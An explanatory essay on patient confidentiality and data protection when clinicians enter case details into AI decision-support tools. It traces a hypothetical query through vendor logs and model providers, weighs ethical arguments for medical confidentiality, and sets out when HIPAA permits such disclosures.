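# Confidentiality and data protection when clinicians use AI decision support

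## What clinical AI systems are asked and what they record

A clinical decision-support system is software that helps a clinician with diagnosis, treatment or other care decisions. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades. In the past three years the category has grown to include chat tools that clinicians question in ordinary sentences, often about a patient they are treating. Whatever the clinician types, pastes or uploads is the *query*. The company that supplies the tool, the *vendor*, usually keeps a *log*, which is a stored record of queries and answers with details such as the account, time and device. The log contains information about both the patient and the clinician, so both have an interest in who reads it. How much it reveals depends heavily on the kind of system and on whose computers the query passes through.

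### The systems a clinician meets

Most hospital clinicians work all day in an electronic record, which holds each patient's notes, test results and prescriptions. The oldest form of decision support, the rule-based alert, runs inside this record and checks every new prescription against rules written in advance, without the clinician asking it to. For example, a rule might trigger a warning when a clinician prescribes ibuprofen to a patient on lithium, because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to toxic levels. The system typically records that the warning appeared and whether the clinician overrode it.

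Predictive scores run in the same place as alerts but use statistics instead of fixed rules. A model uses the vital signs and laboratory results in the chart to calculate, for example, the patient's risk of sepsis over the next few hours. The landscape report by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) and the American Medical Association (AMA) lists predictive analytics among the clinical uses of AI, alongside imaging and documentation. Alerts and scores both use data the hospital already holds, and neither requires the clinician to write anything about the patient.

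Chat tools let clinicians describe a patient's case in their own words. They run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it reply fluently to almost any question. The best-known one for clinicians is OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and writes a short answer with citations. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a study of web traffic, compares it with UpToDate, an older reference work in which experts summarize each topic. A doctor using UpToDate looks up a topic such as "lithium toxicity" and reads an article, while a doctor using OpenEvidence can enter the whole case. *OpenEvidence*, a published review of the product, notes that it can handle long queries that include a patient's several conditions and a number of possible treatments.

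Entering more patient detail gives clinicians better answers but also makes the log more revealing. Carolyn Kaufman, a resident physician at Stanford, told Ruprecht for the CNN report *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* that the tools give the most accurate list of possible diagnoses when she enters every data point about the patient, including imaging findings. She said she has never put protected patient information into a chatbot her hospital had not approved, but that other doctors do.

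Clinicians don't have to type patient details into an assistant that connects to the chart. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a version of the company's chatbot for hospitals with a plugin for Epic, a widely used electronic record. Each user signs in with their own Epic account, and the assistant can read the charts that person has permission to see but cannot change them. This is useful because charts are long and an emergency physician has only minutes to read one. "Every chart is now the same size as 'Moby Dick,'" Joel Gordon, the chief medical information officer at UW Health, said at a panel covered in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. But a connected assistant's software selects which facts leave the record, a choice clinicians make themselves when they type a query.

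The ambient scribe is a related tool. It records the conversation between clinician and patient, turns the speech into text and drafts the visit note for the clinician to correct and sign. It mostly helps with paperwork, but it collects more than any of the others because it records whatever anyone in the room says. In the emergency departments covered by *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 166 of 329 clinicians used a scribe between May 2024 and June 2025. They started 17,780 recordings, of which 13,400 led to a signed note. The other 4,380, about a quarter, did not, though some of these will have been false starts of a few seconds.

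### How many clinicians ask, and about what

People outside the companies knew little about what clinicians type into AI tools until October 15, 2026, when Patel and colleagues published a study of OpenEvidence in *JAMA*. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period 952,008 verified US clinicians sent 271 million queries, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), and physicians accounted for 63.5% of them. The average active user went from 18 queries a month to nearly 40. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked more than doctors did, 44.5 queries a month compared with 37.1.

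The researchers used a language model to sort 38.8 million of the queries by purpose, so the shares below are only as accurate as its labels.

| Purpose of physicians' queries | Share |
|---|---|
| Clinical decision-making, all kinds | 51.9% |
| Treatment and management | 33.1% |
| Drug information | 14.1% |
| Diagnosis | 13.9% |

Clinicians typically ask what to do about a problem that has already been identified, and these questions tend to concern a specific patient. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, told NBC News in the spring that physicians ask about "this particular patient", or one with a given profile, condition and other illnesses, and want to know the right treatment (extract in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*). He put the share of decision questions at 60% then, based on a partial set of 90 million queries; the published figure is lower.

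Many of the questions fall outside the physician's own field, from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians (Yesil, 2026, *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*). The emergency figure is high partly because emergency physicians treat every organ in the body, so nearly any question will count as another specialty's. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the tool at 2.54 times their share of the workforce.

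Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise, pour quelles questions et avec quels risques ?*, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the publisher of *JAMA* licenses content to the company. The study also measured only use, so it cannot show whether the answers were right or helped patients. Neither point gives much reason to doubt the volume of use. If anything, the study's count is conservative. Patel and colleagues counted 556,200 physicians over the entire thirty months, while the company told NBC News that roughly 650,000 US doctors, about 65% of the total, actively use the product. The company may be using a looser definition of a doctor or of active use.

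The study also shows something about the log. Researchers in 2026 could sort the text of questions that went back to January 2024, and could break use down by profession, specialty and years since graduation. They could do so only because the company had kept the queries and had a way to connect them to facts about the people who asked. (Research of this kind is itself a reuse of the log.)

OpenEvidence is only one product, though apparently a dominant one. The best recent figure for physicians' use of AI of any kind comes from the AMA, which surveyed nearly 1,700 physicians in January and February 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that 81% used it professionally. The most common use, summarising research and standards of care, had risen by 26 percentage points to 39% of physicians, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians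 use AI professionally*.

Hospitals did not drive most of this. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes doctors as often bypassing the IT departments that normally vet new software. MaineHealth has not been able to agree terms with OpenEvidence for handling its patients' data, so it shows clinicians a notice, *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, before they click through and use the site.

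Clinicians in Europe use different AI products, but their habits differ less. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in the spring of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a small interview study of general-practice trainees in Germany, found that they mostly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service. The trainees used these tools on their own initiative rather than as part of the practice's systems.

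### The path of one query

Suppose an emergency physician is treating a 41-year-old male firefighter from a town of 6,000. He takes lithium and has a rare metabolic disease that she has never seen before. She opens an AI tool on her phone, describes him in those words without giving his name, and asks whether his lithium dose is safe. Every detail is useful. For example, firefighters sweat heavily and dehydration raises lithium levels, and a town that small may have no laboratory to check his blood next week. The query also suggests a psychiatric diagnosis that she did not type, because doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder.

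The man and his query are invented. The rest of this account is based on what vendors disclose about real tools, mainly OpenEvidence, and, where those disclosures are incomplete, on how such software ordinarily works.

If a clinician uses her phone, the text may stay in the app's storage or the browser's history, where anyone who can unlock the phone could read it. If she uses a hospital workstation, the hospital's network will probably record which site the machine contacted and when. Encryption normally hides the text from the network unless the hospital inspects encrypted traffic.

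To sign up for OpenEvidence, a clinician must provide an NPI, the unique number that the US government issues to licensed providers, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). OpenEvidence's terms of use (2025) also require a name, email address, profession and specialty. epocrates, a drug-reference app, uses a new user's name and postal code to find matching entries in the federal NPI registry, then asks the user to pick their own. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, says it collects data including home addresses, prescribing history, device identifiers, IP addresses and search history.

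When the physician asks about the firefighter, the app can link the query to her name, licence-linked number, specialty and device, and to the minute she asked. Wyse's *openevidence review*, citing the company's privacy policy, also lists advertising identifiers (codes that let advertisers recognise a device across apps) and signals that link one person's devices. OpenEvidence has a public version that works without an account. A query there would not include her name but could still include data about her phone.

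The query then reaches the vendor's servers and enters the log. OpenEvidence keeps questions with the user's account. A second review titled *OpenEvidence* describes email alerts about new evidence on questions users asked earlier, and education credits for reviewing past questions. Neither feature would work if the company deleted each query after answering it. How long a vendor keeps queries depends on settings and contracts, which vary by product.

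The physician can read her own history, and in some circumstances so can the company's staff. In its *Trust Center*, a list of security controls, OpenEvidence commits to giving employees unique IDs for sensitive systems and to keeping live customer data out of development and testing, except when staff need the data to fix a customer's problem. The exception is sensible, but it means an engineer could see the conversation about the firefighter. Colleagues could see it too if the physician shares it. According to OpenEvidence's announcement on patient data, conversations are private by default, and a "Share" button can open one to a person invited by email or to anyone who has the link. The company reserves public links for conversations without patient information, and the physician has to judge whether this conversation qualifies.

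Most vendors run their software on a cloud host's machines rather than their own. OpenEvidence's *Security and Compliance* lists Google Cloud and Vercel, a web-hosting firm, as the company's main hosts. The company encrypts data in transit and in storage, so someone who stole a disk could not read it. However, the vendor's software must decrypt a query to process it, and whoever holds the keys can read the stored copy. OpenAI lets hospitals manage their own keys. The host has little need to know who the physician is, because its customer is the vendor.

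The company that runs the language model that writes the answer may or may not be the vendor. Stanford built a tool inside its electronic record that drafts plain-language explanations of test results using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results*. In such arrangements, the hospital owns the application and another company makes the model. OpenEvidence has instead moved toward its own models, releasing three in September, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

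When the vendor and the model provider are separate, the model generally needs the full description of the firefighter in readable form to answer the question. The vendor usually does not have to send the physician's identity. It can submit the query under its own account, so the provider's log records the vendor but not the physician's name, unless she has pasted in a note she signed.

Before the model writes an answer, the software turns the question into search terms, perhaps the name of the disease plus "lithium" and "renal clearance", and runs them against a collection of papers. OpenEvidence licenses text from journals such as *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and a vendor searching its own copy of such text need not send anything to another company. A tool that searches the open web sends its search terms to a third party. Whether those terms include a detail about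 the patient, such as "firefighter", depends on how the software rewrites the question, and the physician never sees the rewritten version.

The AI's answer appears on the clinician's phone and is logged with her query. It may well begin by restating the case ("In a 41-year-old man with..."), which adds a second description of the patient to the log, and each follow-up question adds more. If she opens one of the cited papers, the publisher's website records that her device visited an article on a rare disease. If she copies the answer into her note, part of the exchange is also in the hospital's record. Drug and medical device advertisers pay for the service, so the company may also record which advertisements she saw.

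With the chart-connected assistant, the clinician would have typed much less, perhaps only "is his lithium dose safe?". The assistant could have read the patient's name, his kidney function and the psychiatrist's notes to answer her. The hospital's administrators would have an audit log showing who used the system and when.

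## What confidentiality means and to whom it is owed

When the emergency physician reads the answer about her firefighter patient, copies of his details may already be on her phone, in the vendor's log and in the log of the company that runs the model. Whether sending them wronged him is partly a legal question. But health privacy law grew out of an older professional duty, and it is easier to understand with that duty in mind.

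### Confidentiality and the words people confuse it with

*Confidentiality* is the duty of someone who receives information in trust not to share it or use it beyond the purpose for which it was given. Some definitions cover only sharing, which is too narrow for AI tools. Bioethics in Context's *Privacy and Confidentiality* (2016), a textbook chapter, describes an obligation not to spread patients' private information without their permission. A vendor that mines its own log to sell advertising may have shared nothing, but it has used information about the firefighter's illness for a purpose he never agreed to. In *Coco v Clark*, a 1969 dispute over a moped engine, an English court took the wider view and made unauthorised use the test of a breach.

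The duty also extends beyond diagnoses to the fact that a visit took place, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Medicine* points out. A physician who told the fire chief that a patient "was in here last night" would breach it even without mentioning the patient's lithium.

Confidentiality, privacy, security and de-identification differ in practice, and a safeguard for one may do nothing for another. Writers on clinical AI often conflate them. For example, Fareed, Fatima and colleagues (2025) sorted 27 studies by ethical concern in *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* and put all four under a single heading.

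| Notion | Meaning | A case in which it holds while another fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The duty of someone who receives information in trust | A burglar copies the files of a careful clinic. The clinic betrayed nobody, but its patients have lost privacy. |
| Privacy | A person's interest in controlling who observes them or knows about them | A doctor confirms a diagnosis to the patient's brother, who already knew it. He learns nothing new, but she has broken confidentiality. |
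| Security | The locks, passwords and encryption that keep outsiders out | A doctor logs in properly, reads her own patient's chart and tells his employer. Every lock worked and confidentiality failed. |
| Data protection | The law on how organisations collect, use and keep records about people | A doctor gossips about a patient from memory. No record is involved, so European data protection law does not apply, but confidentiality fails. |
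| Anonymity | Nobody can tell whom the information is about | Strangers read a woman's abortion record with her name removed. She stays anonymous and loses privacy. |
| Privilege | A rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain communications out of court | A doctor repeats a patient's secret at a party. A court may still refuse to hear her testify about it, but confidentiality has failed. |

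*Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, argues that an intruder in a record room violates patients' privacy but not their confidentiality, because only someone a patient trusted with information can breach its confidentiality. Anyone making a claim about confidentiality therefore has to name a person or institution that agreed to conditions when accepting the information.

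In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004), the US government demanded patients' abortion records with identifying details removed. A federal appeals court said that reading them would invade the women's privacy even if nobody could ever learn who they were, and compared it to strangers abroad looking at nude photographs of an unnamed woman. Removing those details may not even make records anonymous. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that clinical notes stripped of the usual identifiers still contain patterns that point to the patient.

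### Why clinicians owe it

Beauchamp and Childress sort the arguments for medical confidentiality by whether they appeal to consequences, to the patient's rights or to the clinician's promise.

The argument from consequences is that doctors need embarrassing facts to treat people, and patients will hold those facts back, or stay away, if they expect them to spread. On this view, the resulting harm outweighs the good that disclosure would usually do, so clinicians should keep confidences as a general rule. A firefighter who takes lithium may leave it off his list of medicines if he thinks his chief will hear about it, and the next doctor may then give him ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to toxic levels. Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* traces this reasoning back to Hippocrates, along with a related aim of sparing patients embarrassment, discrimination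 and economic harm.

The objection is that there is only patchy evidence that patients avoid care or withhold information when they doubt confidentiality. When Cheng and colleagues surveyed 1,295 high school students in 1993, 25% said they would forgo care if their parents might find out. In a separate survey of 2,224 students, only 8% said they had done so. Some experiments with university students found that stronger promises of confidentiality made no difference to what they revealed. However, two older studies of people in mental health treatment found that patients disclosed less after hearing the limits of confidentiality. The premise probably holds for some patients and some secrets, which is not enough to justify a general rule.

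The argument also depends on patients finding out. If nobody tells the firefighter about the query, it cannot affect what he says to his next doctor. So the argument gives a hospital as much reason to keep quiet about its AI tools as to be careful with them, which seems like the wrong conclusion.

The premises of the argument from rights are that people have a right to decide who knows intimate facts about them, that illness forces them to reveal such facts to a clinician, and that revealing a fact for one purpose does not give up the right for every other purpose. A clinician who passes on such a fact without permission therefore violates the right, even if the patient never finds out.

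Sick people may have limited ability to control who sees their records. In *The "Decrepit Concept" of Confidentiality, 30 Years Later*, Anesi (2012) called a proposal to let patients choose which clinicians may see which parts of their records "both cruel and impossible". He argued that patients can sensibly choose between a teaching hospital and a small private one, but not which consultants should know about a psychiatric diagnosis. Defenders of the right to choose could instead propose consent by category, such as "anyone treating me". That is workable, but somebody then has to decide whether the category includes a software company.

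According to the argument from promise, the profession has publicly promised to keep patients' secrets, patients rely on that promise when they confide, and breaking a promise someone has relied on is wrong even when no harm follows. *Physician-Patient Confidentiality*, a set of teaching notes, quotes the Hippocratic Oath's pledge to keep secret whatever a doctor sees or hears in patients' lives, and the Declaration of Geneva, its modern equivalent, which extends the pledge beyond the patient's death.

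But a promise of confidentiality binds only as far as its terms go, and these terms are vague. The Oath covers things "which ought not to be spoken of outside", without listing them. *The 'deeper meaning' of confidentiality within the physician-patient relationship* (1979) suggests that doctors and patients exclude certain matters from the start, so these never become confidential. This is meant to reassure doctors who agonise over when to break a confidence, but a hospital could just as easily use it to argue that the promise never covered AI queries.

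I would not... 

have told you so much, a patient might protest, had I known how many people would read it. Mark Siegler, a physician at the University of Chicago, heard a complaint of this kind from a man in hospital for a gallbladder operation. He described it in a 1982 article in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which called medical confidentiality a "decrepit concept".

Siegler found that at least 25 and perhaps as many as 100 people had access to the patient's chart (Anesi's summary gives the lower figure as 15). He listed about 75, including 6 attending physicians, 12 residents, 20 nurses, 15 students, 4 financial officers and 4 chart reviewers. All of them had a legitimate reason to open the chart, and the patient responded, "Perhaps you should tell me just what you people mean by 'confidentiality'!"

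Siegler wanted hospitals to limit access to staff who needed it, divide the record into sections, explain to patients what confidentiality meant in a teaching hospital, and let them restrict access to parts of their chart. Anesi replied that a wider circle of people involved in a patient's care can respect the spirit of confidentiality, if not the letter. That seems right, but only if patients know roughly who those people are. Patients interviewed for *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* were still uneasy about who could see their records. One asked for access based on need and for a log that would let patients see who had viewed what and when.

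### Information in its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* suits a crowded hospital better than the idea of secrecy does. In this theory, every setting has norms about what information may go to whom, and privacy is preserved when information moves according to the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. *Privacy*, in *Bit by Bit*, quotes her describing the right to privacy as a right to "appropriate flow of personal information", not to secrecy or control.

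Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as "in confidence". Changing any one of these can change whether the flow is appropriate. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient who expects to discuss their body with a doctor but not their salary. *Bit by Bit* observes that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

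In the firefighter's case, the subject is the patient, the sender is his physician, and the information is his medicine, disease, job and town. If she asks the hospital pharmacist about the dose, the flow of information fits the norms of an emergency department, but if she asks the fire chief how often the man works in heavy gear, it doesn't fit them, even though the answer would help her. *Patient Confidentiality*, an older AMA page, lists the patient's employer among the outside parties, with an exception for workers' compensation claims.

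The vendor is harder to classify. If it uses the text only to answer her, the flow has the same purpose as the call to the pharmacist, although the patient probably doesn't expect the vendor to receive it. If it also uses the text to choose which drug advertisements to show, the recipient is the same but the terms have changed, and the flow looks more like the sale to a marketer. The theory also explains why the patient's job is a sensitive detail here. Everyone in town may know he is a firefighter, but the text connects his job to his use of lithium, which they don't know about.

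*Contextual Integrity*, a set of 2025 lecture slides, defines an acceptable information flow, as a first approximation, as one that conforms to entrenched norms. This test is hard to apply to clinicians' use of chat tools, which is so recent that patients have hardly had time to form expectations about it, let alone entrenched ones. Norms can also be bad. Nissenbaum's fuller version therefore compares a new practice with the old one by how well each serves the purposes of the setting. Medicine exists to treat patients, so there is a good case for a query that helps the physician choose a safe dose and a much weaker one for later commercial use of that query.

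### Whether telling a machine is telling anyone

All of this assumes that the query discloses information to someone. Richard Posner, the judge who wrote the *Northwestern Memorial* opinion, made the best-known argument that it may not. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), he defended the US Defense Department's domestic surveillance programmes and argued that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy".

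He argued that only a sentient being can invade someone's privacy by learning things about them. Because computers are not sentient, he reasoned, their collecting and sorting of data does not affect privacy, and the question arises only when a person reads the results. He added that sorting even protects people, because it keeps most private data from reaching any intelligence officer. In *Warshak v. United States*, a US appeals court said something similar about software that scans email for viruses, though the ruling was later vacated on other grounds.

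The argument is persuasive in medicine. A drug-interaction alert processes every prescription in a hospital, and nobody thinks the software has learned a secret. The staff of OpenEvidence also could not have read more than a small fraction of the queries that clinicians send it.

The most practical reply is that someone can read a stored record later. Posner's "as such" allows for this, and so do vendors' arrangements, such as OpenEvidence's exception for staff fixing a customer's problem. Early ambient scribes typically sent recordings of visits to an outside company, where people reviewed them. This reply is much weaker if the tool keeps nothing after answering.

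Another reply is that the patient loses control when the copy leaves, even if nobody ever looks at it. From then on, whether anyone reads it depends on the holder's choices, security and financial health. Some philosophers, including Kevin Macnish, argue that losing control in this way is not in itself a loss of privacy. In Macnish's example, someone leaves a diary in a café and later finds that a stranger has kept it safe and unopened.

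Macnish may well be right about privacy, but the physician also has a duty of confidentiality and can fail in it without any stranger learning anything. A doctor who leaves a chart on a bus has let the patient down even if the driver hands it in unopened. If Posner's argument succeeds, nobody has invaded the firefighter's privacy yet, but it doesn't follow that his physician was entitled to send the query.

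The reply that has held up best is that a system can act on the information it holds. Bruce Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, compares being watched by a computer with being watched by a dog. The dog cannot tell anyone what it saw, but the computer's output feeds into decisions about people, and the person watched cannot check whether anyone will see those decisions. The computers Posner described in 2005 searched for names, addresses and phone numbers, whereas a current language model can infer a psychiatric diagnosis from a prescription. Software that uses this inference to select an advertisement or flag an insurance application affects the patient even if no person reads the information.

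In Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005), the sociologist Kieran Healy granted that computers aren't sentient and can't really do anything by themselves. If so, whatever they do with the data reflects somebody's instructions. The law professor Daniel Solove, in a post published the same day and now on TeachPrivacy, objected that Posner had ignored the power that such collections of data give their owners and the chilling effect on what people say. He also found the op-ed hard to reconcile with the *Northwestern Memorial* opinion.

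The two positions are compatible, because the government's lawyers would have read the hospital's records. A violation of privacy could depend on a person reading the record, even if the record doesn't name the patient. This is quite demanding for clinical AI, because once an engineer opens the query about the firefighter, it is no defence that the physician left out the firefighter's name.

Chat tools complicate confidentiality in a way that keyword filters did not, because they imitate people. Ryan Calo's *People Can Be So Fake* (2010) draws on psychological research suggesting that people react to such machines as though a person were present. If he is right, a patient may feel overheard by a scribe that talks, whatever happens to the recording, and a clinician may tell a friendly chat window more than she would type into a search box.

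### Textbook, colleague or contractor

Clinicians tend to compare a new tool with something they already know, and that comparison largely determines what duty of confidentiality they think they have.

Searching an AI tool for "lithium toxicity" is much like looking it up in a textbook, which raises no question of confidentiality, although the tool's vendor can record who looked up what. Entering a patient's case is different because the tool receives information about the patient, whereas a book receives nothing from its reader. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, made this distinction in an interview with Healthcare Brew. A physician friend had told her how useful a tool trained on health literature could be, but she said that whether to give it patient data that isn't anonymised was a different question, and one she could not answer.

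A doctor might stop a **colleague** in a corridor and ask, "I've got a man on lithium with a strange metabolic disease, what would you do?" Medicine depends on these conversations, and Stanford HAI notes that US health privacy law allows doctors to share information when they consult one another. The doctor asking should describe only what the question requires. The colleague should keep it confidential and give honest advice, stating its limits. These conversations are a good model for what clinicians type into an AI tool.

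Discussing a patient with a colleague is a poor guide to what happens when a clinician enters the patient's details into a language model. The colleague has taken the same oath, can lose a licence for breaking it, and will probably soon forget the details. A colleague who sold notes of such conversations to drug companies would also lose other clinicians' trust. A language model cannot make a promise, and the company behind it usually belongs to no profession with a disciplinary board. Its log keeps the details, and anyone with access can search them.

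A **contractor** is an outside firm that handles patient information for the hospital, such as a transcription service or a billing company. Here duties come from an agreement. The hospital has to choose the firm carefully and set the terms, and the firm has to follow instructions, protect the data and use them for nothing else. In the United States, for example, a vendor that wants to train its models on de-identified patient data needs a contract with the hospital that expressly allows it to de-identify the data, according to The Health Lawyer's *Privacy Concerns at the Intersection of Generative AI and Healthcare* (2023).

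Of the three comparisons, this one best describes the vendor's position, provided there is a contract. A physician who signs up on her own phone accepts the vendor's terms for herself, not for her hospital. A vendor funded by advertising also serves advertisers, so it doesn't work solely on the hospital's instructions. A contractor normally makes its promises to the hospital, so the firefighter is not a party to them and may be unable to enforce them. Whether a given arrangement makes the query lawful depends on each country's rules.

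### The patient's claim and the clinician's

Confidentiality is owed most obviously to the patient, who can claim it from everyone who accepted his information on condition of keeping it confidential. That includes the physician and the hospital, and the AI vendor if it took on their obligations. The patient can release them from the duty, for example by agreeing that his doctor may speak to his employer. The physician cannot release the vendor on his behalf just because she typed the question into the tool.

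The clinician also has a claim to confidentiality, which writers on medical ethics discuss far less. The question "Is his lithium dose safe?" reveals something about the firefighter and also that the clinician did not know the answer. Anesi defends the right of clinicians to "a private place for their thoughts", arguing that they have to consider frightening and unlikely diagnoses and could not do so freely if every passing thought went straight to the patient. He was writing about the medical record, but American rules have since required most providers to give patients prompt electronic access to their notes. That may make the query box a more attractive place to think, though an odd one, since a company owns it.

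The arguments for patient confidentiality apply to clinicians with varying strength. The argument from consequences applies best, because a doctor who expects her questions to the AI to be used against her may stop asking them, which would leave her patients worse off. The argument from rights is weaker, because her questions concern her professional work, in which patients and regulators have a legitimate interest. The argument from promise depends entirely on what the vendor has told her.

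Companies can already buy prescription and insurance data and use them to target individual doctors with marketing, according to Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret*. The sellers remove patients' identities, but this doesn't protect the doctors, whose identities are what the marketers are paying for. A log of doctors' questions to an AI tool could be worth even more to marketers because, unlike a prescription, which records a decision, a question can show that the doctor is still undecided.

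The two claims can also conflict. If the lithium harms the firefighter, he may want to see exactly what his physician asked and when, while she may want to keep that private. Neither can claim the log as theirs alone, because nearly every line concerns them both.

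## When putting a patient's details into an AI tool is lawful

A query can identify a patient without a name, but if the emergency physician adds the firefighter's full name to her question about lithium, the question clearly identifies the patient. Whether she may send it depends mainly on which tool she uses. Entering the same question can be illegal in a consumer chatbot but legal in a hospital product from the same company, even if both use the same model.

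### Whom the US privacy law binds

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), binds *covered entities* and does not protect health information everywhere it goes. eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions* lists covered entities as health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data from one format to another, and health care providers who send health information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. The firefighter's hospital is a covered entity.

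A hospital's *workforce* includes the physicians it employs. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the rules, defines workforce as people whose work the covered entity directly controls, whether or not it pays them. The hospital is therefore generally responsible when an employed physician types a patient's name into an AI chat window at work.

Under HIPAA, a *business associate* is a contractor that handles protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information, for a covered entity such as a hospital. The hospital needs a written contract, the *business associate agreement* (BAA), before it sends PHI to a business associate.

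HIPAA prohibits covered entities and business associates from using or disclosing protected health information (PHI) except as the regulations permit (J. J. Keller, *§164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, 2026). *Use* includes sharing, examining or analysing the information within the organisation that maintains it (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Regulations*). *Disclosure* means releasing it, transferring it or giving anyone access to it outside that organisation. For example, a physician uses the firefighter's information by reading his chart and discloses it by emailing the chart to another hospital.

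Clinicians most often rely on the permission that covers treatment, payment and health care operations such as quality review and staff training. The hospital does not need the patient's signature for these purposes.

### The consumer chatbot

If the physician types the question into an ordinary chatbot on her phone, she discloses the text because it leaves the hospital. Her best defence is that she was treating the patient. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2010) includes a definition of treatment that covers a provider managing care "with a third party". Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* adds that a covered entity may disclose PHI for its own treatment activities. Together, these seem to make the query lawful.

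*Business Associates*, guidance from the federal health department (HHS), explains that a hospital can send a chart to a specialist or laboratory without a business associate agreement (BAA) because they are providers who will help treat the patient. A chatbot company only processes text for the hospital, so the hospital needs written assurances from it first. HHS says that a covered entity violates HIPAA if it uses a cloud service to store or process electronic protected health information without a BAA.

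HHS has enforced the requirement for a business associate agreement (BAA) against a hospital, though the case did not involve a chatbot. According to Ward and Smith's *Impact of Cloud-Based Software Service Providers on HIPAA Covered Entities*, Oregon Health & Science University settled with the government in July 2016 after keeping the records of more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without a BAA. The case also involved other potential violations.

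A hospital can hardly defend giving patient details to a chatbot company by arguing that the company works for itself and so is not a business associate. That argument weakens the hospital's position, because HHS allows disclosures to a business associate only to help the covered entity do its own work, not for the recipient's own purposes.

The hospital has therefore broken the law. The physician probably won't face a federal fine, as Schoolcraft, Meltzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability*, an article for emergency physicians. But her employer must discipline her, with anything from retraining to dismissal. Criminal liability generally requires wilful misconduct, fraud or personal gain. If she owns her practice and bills insurers electronically, she is the covered entity and the violation is hers.

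According to HHS, a cloud vendor that handles PHI for a covered entity must also follow HIPAA, even if nobody signed a BAA. It has a defence if it corrects the violation within 30 days of when it knew or should have known, unless its ignorance came from wilful neglect. It must then either comply, return the data securely or, if the customer agrees, destroy them. A general chatbot company could plausibly say it did not know that one of its millions of conversations concerned a hospital patient, but a company that advertises its chatbot to doctors would find that harder to argue.

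### Why deleting the chat does not help

The hospital's violation was complete when the physician pressed Enter, because that sent PHI to an outside company without written assurances. Switching off training stops only one later use of the text, and deleting the chat removes a copy, sometimes after a delay. Schoolcraft and colleagues write that deletion "does not retroactively legalize" the disclosure.

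An AI company that keeps none of the text it receives probably still falls outside HIPAA's exemption for mere conduits such as the Postal Service. HHS's *FAQ 2077* limits that exemption to services that only transmit information, with no storage beyond what transmission requires, whereas a language model has to process a patient's details to compose an answer. Schoolcraft and colleagues conclude that even a brief exchange without a business associate agreement can be an unauthorised disclosure, whether or not the company stores the text.

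HHS also treats a cloud company as a business associate if it stores only encrypted data and doesn't have the key. HIPAA therefore applies even if no person reads the data, whereas Posner's argument about machines would require a sentient reader.

Deletion does affect what the hospital must do next. Under HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule, an unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital weighs the kind of data, who received them, whether anyone viewed them and how far it has contained the harm. Proof of quick deletion helps with the last two, so a physician who realises her mistake should tell the privacy office at once. If the hospital cannot show a low probability of compromise, it must notify the firefighter within 60 days and report the breach to HHS.

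### Products that a BAA can cover

The remedy is a business associate agreement (BAA), signed before a clinician enters patient details. Most health systems seem to lack BAAs for outside AI tools; Schoolcraft and colleagues cite a figure of about 23% that have them. Whether a BAA can apply also depends on which version of a product the clinician uses. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the products a BAA can cover, and ordinary consumer ChatGPT is not among them.

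| OpenAI product | Who signs the BAA | Can the physician enter the firefighter's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT | Nobody | No |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, a personal account | The individual clinician | Only if she has authority to sign |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare, or ChatGPT for Enterprise with a "Regulated Workspace" | The organisation | Yes, in the features the BAA covers and if hospital policy allows |
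| The API, which lets a hospital or vendor build its own tool on OpenAI's models, with "Modified Retention" | The organisation that builds the tool | Yes, if BAAs link the hospital to OpenAI, directly or through the vendor |

OpenAI also lists versions for US government customers. Its November 2024 agreement listed only ChatGPT Enterprise and a version of the API that did not save data. The current list allows PHI in the API even where OpenAI retains data. A BAA and zero data retention are separate safeguards, so a hospital that wants both has to ask for both.

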